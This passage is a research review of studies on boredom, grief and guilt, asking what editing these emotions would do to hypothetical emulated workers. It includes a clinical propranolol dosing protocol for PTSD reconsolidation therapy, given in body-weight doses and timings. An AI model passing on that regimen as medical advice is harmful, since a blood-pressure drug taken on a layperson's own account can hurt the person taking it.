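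Geana, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration*, tested the link between boredom and information with a guessing game. Twenty-five students predicted the next number, from 0 to 100, that a virtual machine would produce, and scored more points for closer guesses. In some games the numbers clustered around an average that players could learn, and in others they were completely random. In a third type, the machine showed each number before the player guessed, so players could always get it right. The students rated this third type the most boring and the learnable games the least.

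In a second experiment, 20 students could quit any game for another, and their points counted towards a cash bonus of up to $7. They stayed longest in the learnable games. All of them quit the sure-win games early, although no other game could pay more and most would pay less. People who cared only about points would have stayed, so boredom can't depend only on current pay.

A third experiment showed how crude boredom is. Forty students spent 20 minutes choosing between two virtual slot machines, knowing what they would do afterwards. Those who expected to watch an entertaining educational video were more bored by the slot machines than those who expected to count the words in an article on mathematical typography, even though they couldn't get to the video any sooner by playing differently. The more bored players also tried the less familiar machine more often, but only in the longer games.

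### Attention and purpose

A lack of new information doesn't fully explain boredom. In *Boring thoughts and bored minds* (2018), the psychologists Erin Westgate and Timothy Wilson argue that people get bored when a task demands too much or too little of their attention, and also when it doesn't serve any goal they value. Agrawal and colleagues mention an experiment by Westgate and Wilson in which people found a task less boring when their performance earned money for charity. The task was the same, and there was no more to learn from it.

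The philosopher Andreas Elpidorou argues in *The bored mind is a guiding mind* that boredom makes people aware that their situation is unsatisfactory and pushes them to pursue a new goal when the old one no longer seems attractive or meaningful.

These theories are largely compatible. Agrawal and colleagues treat meaning as one more kind of reward, although they concede that this leaves open where a person's goals come from. But the differences matter to anyone removing boredom from a mind. If boredom depended only on pay and information, a fairly simple program could replace it. If it also depends on whether the work serves something the worker cares about, the program would have to identify what that is.

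### Shocks in an empty room

The most famous experiment in this field seems to show that people will give themselves electric shocks to escape boredom. Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues (2014), in *Just think*, asked students to sit alone in a bare room for 15 minutes with only their thoughts for entertainment. The students had already felt an electric shock and could give themselves another by pressing a button. Of the 42 who had said they would pay to avoid a second shock, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women shocked themselves at least once. One man did it 190 times. The researchers concluded that many people found their own thoughts so unpleasant that they preferred the shock.

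Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014), in *Is thinking really aversive?*, disagreed after looking at the same data. On average, participants rated the thinking as somewhat enjoyable and the shock as only slightly unpleasant. Those who shocked themselves had enjoyed thinking no less than the others. When asked why they did it, 14 of the 18 mentioned curiosity about the shock and only four mentioned boredom. Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014), in *Would you fund this movie?*, replied that they too had expected people to enjoy thinking, and that even giving participants time to choose their topics had not helped much.

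Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022) report four follow-up experiments with 254 people in *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*. They first adjusted the shock until each person found it slightly painful. In the first experiment, 70 people had four buttons, for a familiar, weaker, stronger or random shock. Sixty-two of them shocked themselves at least once, and most people tried all four buttons, though anyone who only wanted a distraction could have pressed the weakest. In a later experiment, helping people to think pleasant thoughts didn't stop them from shocking themselves.

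Eder and colleagues concluded that curiosity was a more likely motive than escape from thinking. They seem to be right, but boredom probably played a part, since people who felt more bored in the first experiment also gave themselves more shocks (a correlation of 0.31). In a Texas A&M news story (2025), the psychologist Heather Lench similarly says that people in monotonous surroundings seek novelty even when the new experience is unpleasant. An emulated worker left alone with a control panel might start pressing buttons for the same reason.

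### Mistakes, cruelty and charity

Boredom also has everyday drawbacks. People make more errors after working on one task for a long time, though this is partly due to fatigue. Bored employees change jobs more often, and Agrawal and colleagues cite a survey in which many workers coped by reading novels or writing letters. In *From delay to forgetting*, Haas and Martarelli link boredom and procrastination with forgetting planned tasks. Easily bored people also gamble compulsively more often, but some other trait may make them both restless and reckless.

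*On the Relation of Boredom and Sadistic Aggression*, by Pfattheicher, Lazarević and colleagues, reported nine studies of boredom and cruelty, which the science writer Emma Young (2022) described in *People behave more sadistically when they're bored*. In one, 129 people sat in a cubicle with three named maggots and a coffee grinder. Some watched a dull 20-minute film of a waterfall and others watched a documentary about the Alps. They were free to put the maggots through the grinder, which had been secretly modified to leave the maggots unharmed. Only 13 people did so, and 12 of them had watched the waterfall.

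In the online studies that followed, bored people could cut a stranger's pay. When they could also raise it, boredom made only those with sadistic tendencies more likely to cut it. When they could not raise it, bored people cut more whatever their personality. In *I enjoy hurting my classmates*, Pfattheicher, Lazarević and colleagues (2023) found that pupils who were bored more often also behaved more sadistically at school (a correlation of 0.36), although this can't show which causes which.

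Boredom may also prompt people to help. Van Tilburg and Igou (2017), in *Can boredom help?*, had some students make 200 guesses about the odds of drawing a coloured ball, then asked how much they would give to an education charity in Zambia. They named €12.94 on average, compared with €5.73 among students who had not done the task. But there were only 31 students, and none had to pay. In a second experiment with 88 students, boredom raised intended donations mainly when the charity seemed effective, which fits the idea that bored people look for something worthwhile to do.

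Müller-Boysen, Pirla and Pfattheicher (2025) ran the best test of whether boredom affects helping and harming in *On the relation between boredom and social behavior*. They recruited 3,568 people online and showed some a more boring video than others. While watching, people could spend money to help another person, to harm them, or on something that affected nobody else, or they could do nothing. Different groups had different combinations of the spending options. Boredom had no clear overall effect on helping or harming, even among people whose personalities inclined them towards one or the other.

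This study deserves more weight than the earlier ones because it was large, participants had to give something up when they chose, and they always had a harmless alternative. Pfattheicher, who led the maggot study, was also one of its authors. So removing boredom would probably not make an emulated worker noticeably kinder or more callous. The effect on the worker's judgment is a bigger concern.

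### Calculating instead of feeling

The worker in the points example could earn the full 109.5 without feeling anything, by following a rule to leave when the next round will yield less than 5. The rule would still work fairly well if the worker misjudged the value of other tasks. A worker who believed that they yielded only 3 would stay for six rounds and earn 106.9, and one who believed they yielded 1 would stay for eleven and earn 90.7. Otto and Daw find in *The opportunity cost of time modulates cognitive effort* that the value of people's time affects how much mental effort they put in, so people may already keep a rough estimate like this.

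The worker would also need some way to tell when its estimate had gone stale, as the other tasks might pay 15 by now. Working out the exact value of checking is usually impossible in practice, but computer scientists have shortcuts. One adds a bonus to each option:

bonus = √(2 × ln n ÷ nᵢ)

Here n is the number of rounds so far, nᵢ is how often the worker has chosen that option, and ln is the natural logarithm. After 20 rounds, an option the worker has tried once gets a bonus of about 2.4, and one it has tried 19 times gets about 0.6. The worker would also need to know how many rounds were left, because a discovery in the last round comes too late to use.

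The hardest part of replacing boredom is measuring whether a task is still worthwhile. Suppose an emulated clerk checks applications for a grant scheme that has quietly run out of money. If software measures the task's value by counting completed forms, the measured value stays the same. A clerk who could get bored might start to question whether the forms had a purpose.

The estimate also has to control what the worker does. Like the vmPFC patients who knew which decks were bad but kept choosing them, a worker might report every day that its task had become useless and still keep doing it.

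### The case for and against the edit

There is no well-known patient who lost only boredom, as there is for fear, so nobody has directly observed what removing it would do. An edit might also remove more than boredom. Antidepressants can weaken people's response to reward in general, and a worker without boredom who also felt less drawn to a better task would have even less reason to switch.

Removing boredom seems defensible for narrow, supervised work. A transcriber with a fixed pile of recordings doesn't need to look for better things to do, because someone else chooses the tasks and checks the results. The employer could build a stopping rule into the scheduling software. Even here, removing boredom may be unnecessary. Boredom builds up over time, so an employer could run a fresh copy for an hour and then start another from the same saved state, as long as the work didn't depend on what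 the earlier copy had learned. Telling the worker truthfully whom the transcripts would help might also make the job less boring.

Open-ended work is different, because deciding what is worth doing is part of the job. A researcher has to recognise when a line of inquiry has stopped producing anything, and an auditor may find a fraud only after getting fed up with the assigned ledger and opening another. The accountant who discovered that the firm was underpaying its pensioners could have found out this way. An accountant immune to boredom would care about the pensioners just as much but might never discover the underpayment.

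Supervisors would be slow to notice that a worker had lost its capacity for boredom, because its work would stay neat and punctual long after it had become pointless. If the worker ran much faster than its owner, even a daily check could come years too late by the worker's own clock. If the owner had made many copies, all of them would have spent those years the same way, with none restless enough to question the work.

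An editor could instead make boredom milder or slower to arrive. This would spare a worker some misery with only a modest loss, as long as boredom still came eventually and the worker was free to act on it. In the points example, a worker who left four rounds late still earned 101.6 of a possible 109.5 points.

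## Grief, painful memories and drugs that dampen them

An edit to suppress fear or boredom would change how a worker reacted to almost everything. Psychiatrists have tried the narrower approach of weakening the feeling attached to a single painful memory. If that works, an editor could help a grieving emulation without removing its capacity for grief. But researchers designed the method for fear, and grief may be a different kind of problem.

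### How recalling a memory might change it

A new memory takes hours to settle into long-term storage, a process called consolidation that requires brain cells to make new proteins. Noradrenaline, which the brain releases under stress, strengthens consolidation by acting on the amygdala. This is partly why people remember a car crash better than the drive before it.

Most neuroscientists used to think that a consolidated memory was fixed. *The surprising subtleties of changing fear memory* describes the experiment that did most to change their minds. Researchers reminded animals of something they had learned to fear, then gave them a drug that stops cells from making proteins. Four hours later the animals were still afraid, but after a day most of the fear had gone. When the researchers waited six hours before giving the drug, it had no effect. Recall seemed to make the memory unstable for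 a few hours, until the brain stored it again in a process called reconsolidation.

Bos, Beckers and Kindt (2014) explain in *Noradrenergic Blockade of Memory Reconsolidation* that a memory seems to become unstable only if the reminder contains a surprise, such as an expected shock that never comes.

Propranolol, a common medicine for high blood pressure and migraine, offers a way to try this in people. It blocks beta receptors, proteins on cell surfaces through which noradrenaline acts. Someone who takes it while a memory is unstable might store the facts again, which depend on the hippocampus, but not the fear, which depends on the amygdala, and so remember the crash without trembling.

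### Fear of a spider picture

Kindt, Soeter and Vervliet tested this on 60 people over three days in *Beyond extinction* (2009). On the first day, participants saw pictures of two spiders and learned to expect an electric shock with one of them. On the second day, 20 people took 40 milligrams of propranolol and 20 took a placebo before each saw the shock picture once, without a shock. On the third day, the researchers showed both pictures again and measured how hard participants blinked at sudden loud noises, since frightened people blink harder.

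The placebo group still blinked harder when looking at the shock picture, but the propranolol group did not. A few reminder shocks brought the fear back only in the placebo group. Both groups expected the shock equally strongly, so the drug seemed to have removed the fear but not the expectation. The other 20 people took propranolol on the second day without seeing the picture, and they stayed afraid. The pill apparently worked only on a memory that someone had just recalled.

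Kindt's laboratory repeated this result several times and then, unexpectedly, failed to. Bos and colleagues gave 44 students propranolol before the reminder, and their fear was intact the next day. It also did not fade, as fear usually does, when they saw the picture repeatedly without a shock. The researchers changed the instructions partway through to make the missing shock more surprising, but this made no difference, and they could not explain the failure. *In Search for Boundary Conditions of Reconsolidation* reports another failure from the same laboratory, although its participants had learned the fear only weakly.

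Some apparent successes may also be misleading. In *Modification of Fear Memory by Pharmacological and Behavioural Interventions during Reconsolidation*, propranolol did not reduce fear of the picture people had been reminded of, compared with a placebo. People who took the drug were less afraid of that picture than of a second picture also paired with shocks, as the theory predicts, but this was because their fear of the second picture was unusually strong.

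Chalkia, Weermeijer and colleagues (2019) also note, in *Acute but Not Permanent Effects of Propranolol on Fear Memory Expression*, that animals that seem to have lost a memory after stronger drugs can sometimes recover it when they receive the same drug again. The memory must therefore have survived in some form. Similarly, an editor who seemed to have removed a feeling from an emulation's memory might only have made the feeling harder to reach.

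### From the laboratory to the clinic

Clinicians have adapted the method for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which people relive a terrible event, avoid reminders of it and stay constantly on guard. *Traumatic memory reactivation with or without propranolol for PTSD* (Roullet, Vaiva and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. A patient first takes 0.67 milligrams of short-acting propranolol per kilogram of body weight, or about 47 milligrams for a 70-kilogram person. A nurse checks pulse and blood pressure every half hour. After 90 minutes the patient takes a larger, slow-release dose and writes a page about the worst moments of the event, in the first person and the present tense.

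A week later the patient takes both doses together, waits 90 minutes, and reads the page aloud to a therapist, adding any missing details. The recall lasts three to ten minutes, and the therapist offers no psychotherapy. The treatment ends after six weekly sessions.

Taking propranolol before recalling the event makes the drug's effect harder to interpret, because it may change how the recall feels as well as how the brain stores the memory afterwards. Roullet and colleagues had little choice but to give it beforehand, since it takes about 75 minutes to reach its peak level in the blood.

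*Reduction of PTSD Symptoms With Pre-Reactivation Propranolol Therapy* (Brunet, 2018) reported a trial of this treatment in 60 adults with long-standing PTSD. Roullet and colleagues tried to replicate it with 66 adults in three French hospitals. Both trials compared propranolol with a placebo and had all patients recall their trauma in the same way. The table gives effect sizes as Cohen's d, the average change in a group's self-rated symptoms divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary. Psychologists usually call a d above 0.8 large.

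| Group | Fall in symptoms | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Brunet, propranolol | 36% | 2.74 |
| Brunet, placebo | 13% | 0.55 |
| Roullet and colleagues, propranolol | 39% | 1.25 |
| Roullet and colleagues, placebo | 34% | 1.41 |

The patients on propranolol improved by about the same percentage in both trials. The trials' results differed because the French placebo patients improved too, and about two-thirds no longer had PTSD a week after treatment. Roullet and colleagues suggest that recalling the event six times, in a safe place with sympathetic staff, was itself a treatment. They also note that half of the patients in the earlier trial dropped out or were excluded. Even in that trial, the drug's advantage was much smaller when clinicians rated the symptoms (1.76 against 1.25).

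One result in the French trial favours propranolol. Among patients with the most severe symptoms, those on the drug kept improving for three months after treatment, while those on placebo worsened slightly. But this came from an exploratory analysis of about half the patients, and the two groups' final scores did not differ reliably.

In *Specific properties changes of traumatic memory in PTSD patients after multiple reactivations*, Taïb, Birmes and colleagues (2025) asked 46 patients 19 questions about what remembering the trauma was like, before and after treatment with propranolol or a placebo. They found no difference between the two treatments. In both groups, patients who recovered more also found the memory less intense and felt less as if they were back in the past, so memories can evidently lose much of their emotional force without the drug.

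Combining the trials has not shown a clear benefit from propranolol. *Updated and rectified meta-analysis shows no effect of propranolol versus placebo* (Steenen, van Westrhenen and colleagues, 2022) pooled four well-run trials on trauma and phobias. On average, people who took the drug were 0.39 standard deviations better off than those on placebo, but the uncertainty ranged from 0.87 better to 0.08 worse. Adding five more trials raised the estimate to 0.52 and greatly widened the uncertainty. Almost all of the increase comes from one trial of 44 people with an implausible advantage of 3.59. Recalculating without that trial gives an advantage of about 0.2, which is small and could easily be chance.

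The newest meta-analysis, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of propranolol in the prevention and treatment* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), is more positive. It combined seven trials with 251 people and found a relative risk of 0.65, so bad outcomes were about a third less common with propranolol. But four of the seven trials gave the drug within hours or days of the trauma, to prevent PTSD rather than to change an old memory. Another compared it with an antidepressant instead of a placebo. Li and colleagues also describe the continued improvement of Roullet's most severe patients as if it applied to the whole group.

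After the Paris terrorist attacks of November 2015, French hospitals offered the treatment more widely. Brunet, Durand-Zaleski and Maatoug (2025), in *Feasibility, Effectiveness, and Cost-utility of Implementing a Reconsolidation-Based Trauma Treatment*, report that 262 of 332 adults chose it over the usual care. These patients had improved slightly more after seven weeks, but after a year the two groups had improved about equally. The results are a good argument for offering a quick treatment, but they provide little evidence of the pill's effect, because patients chose their own treatment and nobody took a placebo.

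### From terror to heartbreak

The trial of this treatment closest to grief involved people whose partners had cheated on them or suddenly left. One participant, according to Nautilus, had lost both her partner and the future they had planned together. In *Treatment of adjustment disorder stemming from romantic betrayal using memory reactivation*, Lonergan, Saumier and colleagues (2022) had 61 people wait four weeks, then gave them propranolol before five weekly sessions in which they wrote or read aloud an account of the betrayal.

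During the wait, their average score on an 88-point distress scale stayed at 51. By the end of treatment it had fallen to 18, an effect size of 1.44. The betrayals had happened about four years earlier on average, so these people probably would not have recovered soon without treatment. Those who came back four months later were still doing well.

But everyone knew they were getting the drug, and there was no placebo group. The French patients improved about as much on placebo as on the drug, so the sessions alone might have caused the improvement here too. The participants were also grieving a relationship rather than a death. Someone who thinks less often about an unfaithful partner is probably better off, but many widows would be horrified to think less often of their husbands.

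### What grief is for

The British psychiatrist Colin Murray Parkes described grief as perhaps the price we pay for love. The idea belongs to attachment theory, which another psychiatrist, John Bowlby, developed to explain why small children protest when a parent leaves. Distress makes a child cry and search, which usually brings the parent back, and adults react similarly when separated from a partner. The reaction is useful because most separations end, but death triggers it too, when searching no longer helps. On this account grief is a side effect of attachment, and removing it might mean removing whatever makes people miss each other.

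In *The Grieving Brain* (2022), the neuroscientist Mary-Frances O'Connor describes grieving as a form of learning. A woman who has been married for 30 years has learned over thousands of evenings that her husband comes home. After he dies, she knows he is dead and may remember the funeral perfectly, but knowing this can't undo so much experience, so part of her still expects to hear his key in the door. Each evening without him corrects that expectation a little, which is why grief takes time.

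Both accounts could be true, with attachment producing the pain and learning reducing it. O'Connor and colleagues scanned 23 women who had lost a mother or sister to breast cancer. When the women saw reminders of the dead relative, those with persistent, disabling grief had more activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in wanting rewards. This activity was also higher in women who reported more yearning. The study was small, but it fits the idea that part of the brain still responds as if the dead person could be reached.

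Most people cope with bereavement better than they expect to. George Bonanno and colleagues (2002) followed 205 people from before their spouse's death until 18 months after it. Nearly half had little depression at any point. Interviews before the death gave no sign that these people were cold or unhappily married. Many yearned for their spouse in the first months, and they also found comfort in remembering the marriage.

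Intense grief persists in about one bereaved person in ten. American psychiatrists can now diagnose prolonged grief disorder in adults who, at least a year after the death, still yearn for the dead person or think of little else nearly every day, and can't function normally.

No drug has a proven effect on grief itself. In a 1999 trial of older people who became depressed after a death, the antidepressant nortriptyline relieved the depression but not the grief. Katherine Shear and colleagues (2016) tested the antidepressant citalopram in 395 people with what is now called prolonged grief. Among those who also had a talking therapy designed for grief, 84% improved with the drug and 83% with a placebo. Without the therapy, 69% improved with the drug and 55% with a placebo, a difference that could have been due to chance.

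In 2021 Holly Prigerson's group published plans to test naltrexone, which blocks the brain's opioid receptors, because yearning for a dead person resembles addiction. Since these receptors also seem to help people feel close to each other, the drug might weaken bonds with the living. Editing a mind to remove yearning would carry the same risk.

### Whether grieving less means caring less

In *Love and Death* (2007), the philosopher Dan Moller argues that our quick recovery from bereavement is disturbing because it seems to show that our husbands and wives mattered less to us than we thought. Bonanno's results count against that conclusion, since the people who recovered fastest had not had worse marriages. But Moller also worries that grief may be how people perceive what they have lost. If so, someone who stops grieving loses sight of something that is still true.

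Michael Cholbi, another philosopher, also thinks that fast recovery can be a pity, but for a different reason. His *Grief* (2022) treats grief as a long activity of paying attention to a relationship that can't continue as before. People build their plans and their sense of who they are around certain others, and in grief they have to work out what remains. Cholbi thinks they gain self-knowledge by doing so.

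This is a better argument against cutting grief short than the idea that tears measure love. It is harder to say whether pain is necessary. The widows and widowers who found comfort in memories apparently still paid attention. But patients with vmPFC damage often failed to act on what they knew, so it would be risky to assume that an emulation would rearrange its life merely because it knew it had lost someone.

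The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, argued against dulling painful memories in *Beyond Therapy* (2003). The Council imagined a witness to a murder who takes a drug to avoid being haunted by it and then comes to see the murder as more tolerable than it was. It also worried that people would escape the remorse they ought to feel for their own wrongdoing, and suggested that victims of atrocities might owe it to others to remember.

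In *Therapeutic Forgetting* (2006), the law professor Adam Kolber objected that the Council treats the feelings people have without drugs as the accurate ones, although stress can make a memory far more painful than it needs to be for someone to understand what happened. Some victims are too distressed to make sense of the event at all, and dampening the memory might help them. Kolber accepted that the law might sometimes restrict dampening, for instance when a witness's memory is evidence, but defended a general freedom to dampen one's own memories.

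Kolber's argument is stronger than the Council's in cases of trauma. Patients still remember the facts after treatment, and the mouse study *Effects of Propranolol, a β-noradrenergic Antagonist, on Memory Consolidation and Reconsolidation* reasonably points out that most patients don't want to forget, only to stop being bothered. The French placebo patients also weaken the Council's case. Their memories became less intense too, after they read a page aloud once a week, and hardly anyone would say that they had falsified their past.

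The Council's murder example is more persuasive when someone other than the witness decides whether to dull the memory. A firm that deleted workers every day would have an incentive to dull witnesses' memories so that they found the deletions tolerable.

### Editing grief in workers who are often deleted

Hanson's scenario has so many short-lived copies that an emulated worker might lose colleagues every day. Not all of these losses would call for much grief. If a copy of a friend runs for an afternoon and is deleted, the friend will be at work tomorrow, lacking only the copy's memories of that afternoon. The old expectation that O'Connor describes would be nearly correct, so the worker would have little to unlearn. But losing a copy who had been a partner for ten years would be a real bereavement, even if a ten-year-old backup of that person still existed.

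Blocking grief in advance would be the most convenient edit for an employer and the most damaging to attachment. If Bowlby's account is right, workers with this edit might enjoy each other's company but wouldn't miss anyone who was gone. They would be slow to ask what had happened to a colleague who stopped answering, and would have less reason to object to a deletion. A supervisor with the edit might know that deleting a long-lived copy is serious and still do it to tidy a schedule. Many of Bonanno's resilient widows and widowers did yearn for their spouses at first, so their resilience doesn't show that the edit would be harmless.

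They are better evidence for shortening grief, since they show that people can love someone and recover quickly. An editor could shorten grief by speeding up the learning that O'Connor describes, which would help the worker accept the loss. But if the editor numbed the ache and left the old expectation alone, the worker might calmly keep saving work for a dead colleague to check. If deletions came every day, shortening grief to an hour would also be close to blocking it altogether.

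Often the employer could just let the worker grieve. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed could take a month's leave in about 43 minutes, though the employer would still pay for a month of computing.

Softening a single memory would disturb attachment least. An editor could weaken the horror of watching a partner's deletion without changing anything else the worker remembers or feels about the partner, including the yearning. Propranolol can't reliably do this in people, but an editor could adjust the stored memory directly. Removing the horror might even help a worker who avoids every reminder of the partner, because the learning O'Connor describes depends on meeting those reminders. The edit is defensible if the worker asks for it and still remembers what happened. If an employer made the edit after every deletion, the repeated edits would add up to blocking grief.

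A firm could also restore the worker from a backup made before the loss, which would require no neuroscience. The worker would wake up cheerful, still attached to the person who died and believing that person was alive. Someone would then have to either break the news, which would start the grief from the beginning, or keep lying to the worker.

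## Guilt and shame as enforcers of moral conduct

People grieve when they lose a friend, whether or not anyone was to blame, but they usually feel guilty as well if the loss was their own fault. People who expect to feel guilty may decide not to do the harm, and shame can hold them back too. Both emotions hurt, so someone editing an emulated worker's mind might remove them to make the worker happier, while an employer with something to hide might remove them for worse reasons.

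### An act or a self

Suppose a nurse gives a patient the wrong dose. A nurse who feels guilt thinks about the dose and the patient and wants to own up and put things right, while one who feels shame thinks about being a bad nurse and wants to avoid everyone on the ward. The psychologist June Tangney distinguishes guilt from shame in roughly this way, and most researchers have followed her. According to *Intersubjectivity and interaction as crucial for understanding the moral role of shame*, Tangney and Dearing argue that a self is much harder to change than an act, so shame makes people withdraw or lash out, while guilt makes them apologise and try to undo the harm.

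Small children seem to behave as this account predicts. *The expression of self-conscious emotions and their motivational and communicative function* describes an experiment in which toddlers accidentally broke an experimenter's "favourite" toy. Those who confessed or tried to repair the toy were later quicker to help the experimenter with something unrelated, and helped more often. They may have been more helpful to begin with.

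In *Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt*, Miceli and Castelfranchi (2018) think Tangney distinguishes the two emotions in the wrong way. People can feel guilty about being selfish, which is a trait, and ashamed of one flaw without condemning their whole selves. Miceli and Castelfranchi think guilt is about harm a person feels responsible for, and shame is about falling short of the person one wants to be, so people can be ashamed of a disability but can't feel guilty about it unless they think they caused it. Miceli and Castelfranchi also reject the old idea that shame needs an audience, since people can feel it when they are certain nobody will ever find out.

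Their most damaging criticism is that much of the research uses a questionnaire, TOSCA, that mostly counts a wish to make amends as guilt and a wish to withdraw as shame. When a study using it finds that guilt-prone people make amends, that result is partly built into the questionnaire. Scores on its guilt scale also have little or no relation to how much guilt people feel.

### The price of letting someone down

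Economists avoid some of this trouble by defining guilt through choices. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2007), in *Guilt in Games*, assume that people dislike leaving others with less than they expected:

utility = own payoff − θ × the amount by which the other person is let down

θ (theta) measures a person's sensitivity to guilt. Suppose a trustee in the trust game holds 40 units and the investor expects to get 20 back. Keeping everything is worth 40 − 20θ to the trustee and returning 20 is worth 20, so the trustee returns the money only if θ is above 1. Returning only part of the 20 is never better than both of these options, because each unit returned costs the trustee one unit and reduces guilt by θ units.

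The investor's expectation matters as much as the trustee's conscience. Here are the same choices for a trustee with a θ of 1.5:

| Investor expects | Utility of keeping all 40 | Utility of returning what the investor expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 40 | −20 | 0 |

This trustee hands over everything if the investor seems to expect it, but owes nothing to an investor who has learned not to expect anything. If real guilt works like this, it benefits demanding people more than meek ones.

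Battigalli and Dufwenberg also separate "simple guilt", which depends on how much a person lets someone down, from "guilt from blame", which depends on how much the victim holds the person responsible. In one example, Cleo has $2, and Ann and Bob can each try to steal it. A lone thief gets the full $2. Cleo will see that the money has gone but not who took it. With a θ of 1.5, a lone thief's simple guilt is 1.5 × 2 = 3, which outweighs the $2, so neither steals. If Cleo suspects them equally, the thief's guilt from blame is half that, 1.5, which is less than the $2, so stealing is worthwhile.

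### Promises to a stranger

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, tested the theory on students in Santa Barbara. Player A could stay out, leaving both players with $5, or trust player B. If A trusted B, B could either take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave A $12 unless it came up 1. If A got nothing, A couldn't tell whether B had taken the $14 or rolled a 1.

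Being selfish gains B $4. If B thinks A is 80% sure that B will roll, and so expects $8 on average, a θ above 0.5 is enough to make B roll. If B thinks A is only 40% sure, θ has to be above 1. A promise should therefore make B feel guiltier about cheating, because it raises what A expects. In some sessions B could first send A a handwritten note, and notes that promised to roll led to much more cooperation. The researchers asked each B to guess how much the A's trusted the B's, and the answers fitted the theory. But B's gave these guesses after choosing, so a B who had already decided to roll may simply have assumed that people expected it.

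Fear of a bad reputation doesn't explain the result. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports that repeating the experiment under a double-blind procedure, designed to remove concern about what an outsider might think, produced results statistically indistinguishable from the originals.

Researchers disagree more about whether guilt over disappointing A explains the effect of promises. Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, found that changes in expectations could not account for it, and concluded that people want to keep their word for its own sake. But when Charness and Dufwenberg (2008), in *Broken Promises*, let players send only a bare promise rather than write their own note, players behaved much as if there had been no message. A promise seems to need something personal in it, so a pledge that every emulated worker ticked on its first day would probably achieve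 very little.

### Choosing not to know

Guilt depends on knowing about the harm, and people can choose not to find out. *Seemingly altruistic behavior and strategic ignorance in a dictator game* describes the original demonstration. People could choose either $5 each for themselves and a stranger, or $6 for themselves and $1 for the stranger, and 26% took the selfish option. Others knew only their own payoff but could look up the stranger's. Only 56% did, and 63% chose selfishly.

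*Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries* (Molho, Soraperra and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 7,978 people. According to the University of Amsterdam's *Guilt makes us more prosocial* (2025), 60% chose the option better for the stranger when they knew the consequences, compared with 41% when they could avoid knowing. The gap appeared across all the countries. Knowing the consequences made more difference to people who leaned towards guilt rather than shame on a questionnaire about imagined offences.

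Nobody measured guilt during the choice, and people may also skip information for reasons unrelated to conscience, as *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* argues. Still, it is hard to explain why guilt-prone people responded more if guilt played no part.

Molho and colleagues also tried to induce shame by telling some participants that everyone in the study would see their choices online. This made almost no difference, even to people prone to shame, but the audience consisted of anonymous strangers. In a research briefing, *Wilfully ignoring inconvenient information decreases prosociality across diverse cultures*, Molho accepts that observers who could remember a choice and act on it later might have much more influence.

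### Patients who feel less guilt

Patients with damage to the vmPFC show how weaker guilt might affect conduct. In *Economic Games Quantify Diminished Sense of Guilt in Patients with Damage to the Prefrontal Cortex*, Krajbich and colleagues (2009) had six of these patients play several games with money. The patients gave away less than other people and were less trustworthy. They had normal expectations of others' behavior, and their choices were no more erratic than other people's.

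Krajbich and colleagues fitted a model in which guilt is the discomfort of ending up with more than someone else. In the earlier example, a trustee who keeps all 40 while the partner has nothing is 40 ahead. An even split becomes more attractive than keeping everything once each unit of advantage causes more than half a unit of discomfort. The patients' choices implied that being ahead bothered them unusually little.

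This finding is narrower than it sounds, because Krajbich's model infers guilt from what people do with money. Lockwood's patients put in less effort to earn money for a stranger, when they had done nothing to feel guilty about. A person who gave other people's gains less weight would also look guiltless in the model. On both readings, the patients' knowledge was intact. Moretto and colleagues likewise found that their patients endorsed returning favours on a questionnaire about as strongly as healthy people did, although they paid back less in the trust game.

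### After prison

The best evidence on serious wrongdoing comes from people who had already offended. In *Two Faces of Shame*, Tangney, Stuewig and Martinez (2014) assessed 476 jail inmates soon after they arrived. They interviewed 332 of them again a year after release about arrests and undetected crimes, and checked the arrest records of 446.

Inmates who were more prone to guilt were less likely to reoffend. Shame did not reliably predict reoffending overall, because it had two opposing effects. Shame-prone inmates were more likely to blame other people for their troubles, and those who did tended to reoffend, while those who didn't were less likely to. The wish to hide, more than a low opinion of oneself, accounted for both effects. In an extract in Pacific Standard's *Can Shame Predict Whether a Released Felon Will Reoffend?*, the researchers suggest that hiding may keep people away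 from criminal friends or give them time to think. Removing the urge to hide might therefore remove something useful along with the harm.

Guilt-prone inmates may have differed from the rest in other ways that kept them from committing more crimes. But the result agrees with the experiments, and it concerns crimes, which matter more than the few dollars at stake in a classroom experiment.

### Shame as a forecast

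The psychologist Daniel Sznycer and colleagues have a theory that would explain why shame would restrain people less than guilt in private. *The evolution of shame and its display* describes shame as a prediction of how much less others would value a person for doing something, weighted by the odds that they would find out. If exposure would lower others' regard for someone by 100 points, a 50% chance of exposure should cause as much shame as a certain loss of 50 points, and a 1% chance should cause almost none.

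The first half of the theory has good support. *The Shame System Operates With High Precision* reports that people in the United States and India anticipated more shame over acts that people in their own country would judge more harshly. The match was close even among similarly disgraceful acts, and the effects were large to very large. These results don't test whether shame is also weighted by the odds of discovery, and Miceli and Castelfranchi's examples of entirely private shame count against that idea. If shame is weighted this way, though, a worker with shame but no guilt would behave well in front of colleagues and much less well alone.

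This makes guilt more important to keep than shame, but shame may still be useful. Tangney and Stuewig observe that the only people with no capacity for shame are psychopaths, and they think some shame in an offender is better than no self-criticism at all.

### What these emotions cost

Abnormal guilt is common in depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder and post-traumatic stress, according to *Self-Conscious Emotions and the Right Fronto-Temporal and Right Temporal Parietal Junction*. An emulated worker might feel guilty because an employer kept it running and deleted its identical colleague, though it had no say in the decision. Guilt also doesn't reliably lead people to make amends. Miceli and Castelfranchi cite evidence that guilty people often punish themselves, which helps nobody, and that some protect themselves by deciding that the victim deserved it.

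Guilt can also make a conscientious person too cautious. Battigalli and Dufwenberg describe Ann choosing for Bob between a safe $5 and an even chance of $12 or nothing. Suppose Bob expects her to gamble, and so expects $6 on average. If she does, he gets nothing half the time, so his average disappointment is $3. If she plays safe, he is certain to be disappointed by $1. Guilt therefore pushes Ann towards the safe option, although it leaves Bob with less on average. An emulated doctor who dreaded disappointing patients might avoid good treatments that sometimes fail.

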